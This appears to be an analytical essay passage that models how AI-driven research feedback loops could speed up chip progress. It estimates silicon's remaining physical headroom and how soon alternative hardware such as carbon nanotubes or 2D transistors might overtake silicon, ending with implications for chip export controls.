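*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

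A simple version with two sectors shows how this works. Open Philanthropy, in its summary of Davidson's earlier report, calculates the effective computing behind an AI model as software quality × computing per dollar × spending. With spending fixed, suppose that the number of AI researchers is proportional to the first two, multiplied together. If total research effort grows at a rate *g* in both sectors, then

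growth of AI research capacity = (*r* for software + *r* for chips) × *g*

When the two values of *r* add up to more than 1, research capacity grows faster than the effort that produced it, and progress accelerates. Forethought also uses this addition rule and attributes it to earlier work by the four economists who built the 2026 model.

Better chips can help AI progress accelerate even if AI does little of the chip research. Suppose *r* for software is 0.8, so software progress alone would slow down. If AI supplies 5% of the inputs to chip research, and *r* for chip research is 5 when all inputs are counted, chips add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The total is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. This calculation includes only the technological loop, and higher revenue from chips and AI services could add to the effect.

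Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years, meaning that growth became infinite. They found that slow tasks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, automation proceeds gradually and growth barely rises for decades.

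Six years is only enough for about three process generations at two years each. Most of the early acceleration would therefore have to come from software and from new chip designs that existing factories can make. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested models of this kind mainly against growth of a few percent a year. The models can also break down when research effort becomes extremely large, because some problems must be solved in sequence.

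Forethought puts the odds of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone and 75% for software and chip technology together, again assuming full automation and no human obstacles. If the two loops were independent, with odds of 50% for software and 65% for chip technology, the chance that at least one accelerated would be higher, at about 83%, even before they reinforced each other. But they are not independent, because both would be weaker if extra computing or intelligence turned out to be of little use for research.

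### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, although a company can use a new chip only after making it. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead models such loops as a series of discrete rounds. The time per round then becomes a key quantity, along with the improvement in each round.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a second Forethought essay, compares these delays. Training a new AI model takes about three months. Bringing new chip technology into factories takes months, and making enough of the new chips takes many more. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but it would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, based on the growth in Nvidia's AI chip sales. Building new fabs takes years.

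Delays of months are more realistic for chip designs than for manufacturing processes. OpenAI expected its Jalapeño chip to enter data centers about 13 months after tape-out. A better lithography machine takes longer to have an effect because ASML has to build it and a chip maker has to install it before production can start. Chan and colleagues say hardware cycles typically take years.

Suppose that every round doubles computing per dollar. The first round takes two years of research, and each later round takes 57% as long as the one before, as in the original example. Ten rounds then take 4.7 years. Adding a fixed year per round for making and installing the chips raises this to 14.7 years. Progress still speeds up at first but levels off at about one doubling a year, twice the pace of Moore's law. Going faster would require larger improvements per round or shorter delays.

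AI could help with both. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a study of how hardware development has become faster, reports that recent AI agents have made it easier to generate, repair and check designs, but that their ability to deliver working chips is not yet established. Checking designs faster does little to shorten the year in the example, since most of that time comes after tape-out.

Old chips also dilute the effect of new ones, because AI researchers run on both. If the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold and no chips are retired, the latest year's chips provide 60% of the total. If additions grew by only 41% a year, the pace of Moore's law, that share would be 29%. Today's rapid turnover therefore depends on rising investment as well as better chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, accounts for the difficulty of expanding production by making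 rapid increases in computing more expensive. It also lets users cap hardware efficiency.

### How much room is left

Acceleration can't continue once chips approach physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the energy that computing needs to estimate how much further chips can improve. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

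An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which is lower by a factor of about three million. Transistor counts grew by roughly that factor from 1971 to 2014. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond this limit.

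Silicon CMOS has much less room to improve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that its energy efficiency can still rise 50- to 1,000-fold, or about six to ten doublings. Forethought uses a figure of 200-fold. One reason for the limit is transistor size. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers, about three atoms.

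These limits apply to computing per joule, but the loop depends on computing per dollar. Cheaper manufacturing could keep the loop going for a while after energy efficiency stopped improving, but electricity would then make up a growing share of the cost of computing.

The returns to research would probably fall well before chips reached the limit, and Davidson's earlier model assumes that *r* declines toward zero as they get closer. For example, if *r* starts at 4 and falls in proportion to the number of efficiency doublings left, it reaches 1 after three quarters of the doublings, and acceleration ends. If CMOS can improve 200-fold, this happens after about a 50-fold gain. If chips can reach Landauer's limit, it happens when they are about 70,000 times as efficient as today.

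Most of that second figure depends on new hardware replacing silicon CMOS. Davidson's report notes that progress could be faster with a new technology. Early improvements might be easy to find, which would raise *r* again, but researchers would first have to make the technology work well enough to compete with silicon.

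## What this implies for when new kinds of hardware arrive

Researchers have built working photonic, superconducting and carbon-nanotube circuits, but nearly all computing still runs on silicon CMOS. Before a new kind of hardware can arrive, someone has to finish the research and set up volume production, and the product then has to compete with silicon chips that have kept improving. A threshold model can estimate how long the remaining work will take, and a race model can estimate when the new hardware will catch up with silicon. AI could also delay new hardware, because it can speed up research on silicon as well as on the alternatives.

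### Research followed by a fixed wait

Suppose that a device needs a fixed amount of research, followed by a fixed number of years in which companies build machines, equip a factory and test the product. Research effort on the device grows by 7% a year, about as fast as effort on Moore's law did. If today's effort is 1, the research completed after *t* years is

(*e*^(0.07*t*) − 1) ÷ 0.07

Take a device that would arrive in 20 years without further help from AI, after 12 years of research and 8 years of waiting. With *t* at 12, the formula gives 18.8, so the device needs as much work as today's researchers would do in 18.8 years. If AI multiplies effective effort by *m* from now on, the research takes

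ln(1 + 1.316 ÷ *m*) ÷ 0.07

years, where 1.316 is 18.8 × 0.07. Doubling the effort shortens the research from 12 years to 7.2, and a tenfold increase shortens it to 1.8. Adding the eight-year wait, the device arrives after about 15 years or 10 years.

The gain is smaller if AI systems and people duplicate each other's work, so that λ is below 1. The table shows the years until arrival, with a 20-year baseline in every column.

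| Effective research effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged by AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Doubled | 15.2 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| Tenfold | 9.8 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Unlimited | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With λ at 1, the first doubling of research effort saves almost five years. Going from a tenfold increase to unlimited research saves less than two more years. Halving the wait would save four years in every row, nearly as much as that first doubling. A company that already has plenty of AI researchers would therefore gain more from building and testing a factory faster.

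The result depends heavily on how the 20 years divide into research and waiting. If the device needs only 4 years of research but 16 years of factory work, a tenfold increase in effort brings it forward by just three and a half years. The result also depends on when AI increases the effort. In the original example, if the tenfold increase doesn't come until five years from now, the device arrives after about 14 years instead of 10.

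The AI gains that companies have published so far would make little difference to when the device arrives. A 6% increase in research output, the earlier estimate for AI circuit optimization, would bring it forward by about half a year, even if AI helped as much with new devices as with silicon.

### The race with silicon

A new device can be ready for production and still be a poor purchase. Suppose that it starts with a hundredth of silicon's computing per dollar, but improves by 50% a year while silicon improves by 20% (both as continuous rates). The gap then closes by 30% a year, and the newcomer catches up after

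ln(100) ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) ≈ 15 years

AI could change either growth rate, or both.

| Scenario | New device, growth per year | Silicon, growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from AI | 50% | 20% | 15 |
| AI speeds up only silicon | 50% | 30% | 23 |
| AI adds 10 points to both | 60% | 30% | 15 |
| AI doubles both rates | 100% | 40% | 8 |
| AI speeds up only the new device | 75% | 20% | 8 |

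AI delays the new device whenever it adds more percentage points to silicon's growth rate than to the new device's. If it multiplies both rates by the same factor, the new device gains more, because its rate was higher to begin with.

In the near term, AI may well help silicon more than new kinds of hardware, because most of the published gains are in silicon circuit design and researchers have fewer measurements of unfamiliar materials to train a model on. Silicon's advantage could shrink once AI can run laboratory experiments well.

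Silicon's rapid improvement in the past helps explain why competing hardware has made so little headway. According to Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, which reports on a roadmap from the Belgian chip research center imec, logic density grew by 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, faster than the 25% estimated earlier from Moore's breakdown. With silicon improving at that rate, equivalent to 40.5% in continuous growth, the newcomer in the example would have needed 49 years. If silicon improved by only 9% a year, the density growth that TSMC plans for its next generation, the newcomer would need 11 years.

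Silicon's developers don't expect to run out of improvements soon. In June 2026, IBM presented a transistor design called Nanostack for a 0.7-nanometer generation. IBM expects the design to make at least another decade of progress possible, according to *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026).

A physical limit on silicon would cap how long AI can delay new hardware. Forethought estimates that silicon CMOS can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it is now. If the same limit applies to computing per dollar and AI raises silicon's growth to 30% a year, silicon reaches the limit after about 18 years and stops improving. The new device has to improve 20,000-fold to match it, which takes just under 20 years at 50% a year, rather than the 23 it would take without the limit. Making silicon improve even faster wouldn't postpone that date.

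All of these results assume that the new device's rate of improvement does not fall. In the basic example, it has to become more than 2,000 times as good in 15 years, while silicon becomes about 22 times as good. Few technologies have improved that fast for so long, so the assumption needs support.

### Whether a new technology starts with easy ideas

A young technology could improve quickly because its easy ideas haven't been used up yet. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of economic growth on this possibility. In its model, established firms improve their products until they run out of ideas, and new firms bring in products with fresh room for improvement. The economy can then grow at a constant rate even though every product line eventually stops improving. The paper's examples include the shift from vacuum tubes to transistors and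 then to integrated circuits.

In the model, most of the benefits of a new product come after it arrives. When Aghion and colleagues fit the model to data on US businesses, income per person grows by 2% a year, and improvements to existing products account for 1.78 percentage points of that. New products slightly lower average quality when they appear, because they start out worse than the products already on sale. They matter because they can keep improving after the old ones have stopped improving.

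This works only if newcomers start close to the current standard. Aghion and colleagues put their starting quality at 87% of the average. If every new product instead started from the same fixed level, improvements to the old one would be lost when it was replaced, and average quality would eventually stop rising. They cite evidence that newer US factories start out more productive than earlier ones did. But the 87% comes from the size distribution of US workplaces, so it is weak evidence about computing devices. A device with a hundredth of silicon's performance starts at 1%, and climbing from there to 87% takes almost all of the 15-year race.

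Carbon nanotubes show that new hardware can start decades behind silicon but can also borrow from existing chipmaking. In 2019, researchers built a 16-bit processor entirely from nanotube transistors. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* compares it to Intel's 80386 of 1985, which puts it 34 years behind silicon. Carnegie Mellon University (2025) announced circuits with nanotube transistors made by SkyWater, a US contract manufacturer, using a 90/130-nanometer process. Silicon chips reached that stage in the early 2000s, so the lag shrank by about a decade in six years.

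The nanotube researchers could move this quickly because they used factories and lithography machines that the silicon industry had already developed. The comparison covers only how fine the manufacturing process is, so nanotube circuits may still be much further behind in cost and reliability.

A new device also has less room to shrink than silicon once had. In 1971, silicon transistors were thousands of times larger than atoms, and engineers could keep shrinking them for decades. A carbon nanotube is already about a nanometer wide. Its potential lies more in using less power and allowing circuits to be stacked in layers.

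If a new device were as easy to improve as silicon was in 1971, an eighteenth of the 2014 research effort would be enough to improve it by 35% a year. An eighteenth of the industry's $92 billion research budget in 2019 is only about $5 billion. This is the most favorable case, because a new device may have difficulties that silicon never had. Nanotube makers, for example, have to separate semiconducting tubes from metallic ones, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing After Carbon Nanotube FETs* explains.

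Some evidence that fields renew themselves in this way comes from the study of economics articles described earlier, in which Aghion and colleagues also found that lasting new combinations of topics kept appearing at a steady rate. This may not hold for chips, because switching to a new kind of hardware can require building a factory.

### How falling returns in silicon move research elsewhere

Companies have more reason to study alternatives as silicon gets harder to improve. With β at 0.2, research productivity halves after five doublings of the transistor count. Suppose a dollar spent on an alternative is expected to return half as much value as a dollar spent on silicon. After five more doublings, the two would be equally attractive. This would take 17 years if the transistor count grows by 20% a year, but less than 12 if AI raises the rate to 30%.

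Faster progress in silicon therefore makes it harder for alternatives to catch up, but it also uses up silicon's remaining ideas sooner and frees researchers to work on those alternatives. The race model leaves out this second effect because it keeps the newcomer's growth rate fixed.

The shift can be large for a small field. If 0.1% of chip researchers work on a device and the industry moves another 1% of its researchers there, effort on the device rises 11-fold. Even without AI, this brings the arrival date forward by ten years in the threshold model if λ is 1. But expanding so suddenly would probably duplicate a lot of work, and silicon researchers would need time to learn the new field.

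### Lead times in past cases

Both models need realistic lead times. The table shows how long three technologies took from the first demonstration to volume production.

| Technology | First demonstration | Later milestone | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET transistors | 1989 | 1997: research program at Berkeley | 2011–2012 | 22–23 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 1986 | 2008: first test chips | 2019 | 33 |
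| Carbon-nanotube transistors | 1998 | 2020: made in commercial factories | None yet | 28 so far |

A FinFET is a silicon transistor whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin, so the gate can control it from several sides. Researchers at Hitachi demonstrated it in 1989, according to IEEE. *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) traces Intel's version to work that began at Berkeley in 1997. Intel planned volume production for the end of 2011, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* dates the FinFET's commercial use to 2012.

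Chip makers adopted FinFETs when flat transistors began to leak too much current at around 22 nanometers. If researchers had perfected the design ten years earlier, manufacturers would have had little reason to pay for it. FinFETs are also still silicon CMOS, and manufacturers could make them mostly with existing factory equipment, so a device that needs new materials would probably take longer than 22 years.

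The history of EUV lithography is unusually well documented, although EUV is a way of making silicon chips rather than a new kind of hardware. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes how Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images to a disbelieving audience in 1986. A US research consortium formed in 1997 aimed to have a machine ready for factories within seven years, by 2004. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, 16 years after the consortium formed, and the first products made with EUV came out in 2019, 22 years after it formed.

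Competition from older technology contributed to the delay. Engineers found ways to print finer patterns with existing deep-ultraviolet machines, which VerWey writes made EUV less urgent. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometer chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older method and only nine with EUV, but the older method worked and let chip makers keep using machines they already owned. This is the case in the race model where only the established technology speeds up.

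The EUV dates also allow a rough estimate of how much sooner AI might have made EUV available. The estimate treats the 22 years up to the first test chips as research and the remaining 11 as a fixed wait, and assumes that research effort otherwise grew by 7% a year and that λ was 1. Doubling effort from the start would then have brought EUV forward from 2019 to about 2012, and a tenfold increase would have brought it forward to about 2001. However, the older machines were still good enough in 2001. AI might also have shortened the last 11 years, since ASML was still doing research then, struggling to make the light source powerful enough.

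Carbon-nanotube transistors have already taken longer than FinFETs did. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and IBM demonstrated them separately in 1998. A Stanford team built a complete computer from them 15 years later, in 2013, as Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017) recounts. MIT News reports that until 2020 the transistors were mostly "artisanal" products of university laboratories. That year, researchers made them on standard 200-millimeter wafers in two commercial facilities.

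New kinds of hardware may enter the market without outperforming silicon. In the SkyWater circuits, nanotube transistors and a new type of memory sit on top of ordinary silicon transistors. Carnegie Mellon University reports four times the computing throughput of a comparable design of the same area without nanotubes. The process stays at or below 415 °C, cool enough to add the new layers without damaging the silicon underneath. A device that adds something to a silicon chip can arrive much earlier than the race model implies, because its benefits only have to justify its added cost.

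These lead times leave out the technologies that failed. In 1997, an industry task force ranked three other lithography methods ahead of EUV, and none of them became the industry's next standard. Nikon gave up on one of the three, electron projection, in 2005. A typical laboratory device may therefore never reach volume production, and an average over successful cases does not measure that risk. AI could help researchers recognize and abandon hopeless approaches sooner.

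### Published forecasts

Imec labels future chip generations in angstroms (tenths of a nanometer), so A7 stands for 0.7 nanometers. Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* projects that chip makers will stack the two types of silicon transistor on top of each other from A7 onward and keep this design until at least A3. They would replace the silicon channel with a two-dimensional (2D) material, one or a few atoms thick, only after that.

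The dates for the silicon generations are uncertain. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) gives 2038 for A3, while eeNews Europe's *Imec adds 2D semiconductor channels to logic scaling roadmap* gives about 2035. Wccftech gives 2046 for transistors made with 2D materials.

The roadmap also indicates how fast silicon would be improving by then. According to TrendForce, the A5 generation should arrive in 2035–2036 with transistor gates 42 nanometers apart and cells 64 nanometers high. For A3, the figures are 39 and 50. Spacing times height is therefore 27% smaller for A3 than for A5, so 38% more circuitry fits on a chip of the same size. Over two to three years, this is growth of 11–16% a year. Any new device would therefore still be competing with improving silicon in the late 2030s.

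A 2046 date for 2D transistors is 20 years away, the same as the baseline in the threshold model. If that date assumes research at the usual pace and 12 of those years are research, doubling effective effort would bring 2D transistors forward to about 2041. A tenfold increase would bring them forward to about 2036, before imec expects silicon to reach A3. Chip makers might then skip the last silicon generations, or delay the switch until they had earned back their investment in them.

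Engineers have already begun the factory work for 2D transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details progress on fabbing 2D transistors a few atoms thick* notes that laboratories had demonstrated these transistors for more than a decade, but only with small wafers and custom tools. Intel and imec then showed that key steps can work on the 300-millimeter wafers that modern factories use. *TSMC, ASML and Imec push 2D transistors toward manufacturing* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the three organizations demonstrated a way to make both types of 2D transistor on wafers of this size. This suggests that some of the fixed wait can overlap with the research.

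Forecasts for other kinds of hardware are less precise. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of nerve cells and save power by sending signals only when something changes. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that they and related designs will have a large economic impact over the next 10 to 20 years, especially designs that compute inside the memory or with analog signals. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes neuromorphic and in-memory computing as closer to use than quantum computing, which it calls embryonic.

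New kinds of hardware may take longer to arrive for the largest AI models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that neuromorphic chips can't run these models yet. Photonic processors still lack optical memory, have limited precision and lose efficiency when converting signals between light and electricity. Using light to move data between chips is closer to being practical.

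The roadmap *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of making AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, partly by using AI at every stage of chip design. The plan relies on better AI models as well as better hardware, including photonic and analog devices. Meeting the goal would require growth of 69% a year. If improvements in silicon supplied half of the doublings, silicon would improve by about 35% a year. The newcomer in the race model would then need about 30 years to catch up, or 20 if silicon could improve only 200-fold. A successful program of this kind could therefore make computing much better while delaying the replacement of silicon.

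Davidson and colleagues also assume a large role for AI in their analysis of self-reinforcing progress. They acknowledge that discoveries in basic materials science sometimes take very long to reach chips, but they don't expect this to slow progress much, because chip design and lithography contribute more and AI would shorten the delays. That argument is reasonable for silicon but weaker for nanotubes and 2D materials, where much of the remaining work is materials science.

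### Rules that depend on today's chips

When new hardware arrives matters for AI policy because governments can control access to AI partly through the machines that make its chips. VerWey explains that the most advanced AI chips all depend on EUV lithography, that ASML is the only supplier and that the Netherlands blocks sales of the machines to Chinese companies. New hardware that didn't need EUV could weaken this control. SkyWater's nanotube circuits, for instance, use a much older manufacturing process, although they are nowhere near replacing leading AI chips. Rules that define powerful chips by digital operations per second might also not cover an analog or photonic processor. If such hardware is 20 years away, governments can rely on the present controls and revise them gradually. If AI shortens the research to two years, most of the warning time would come from the time needed to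 equip factories, so regulators would need to watch for pilot lines and equipment orders as well as finished chips.
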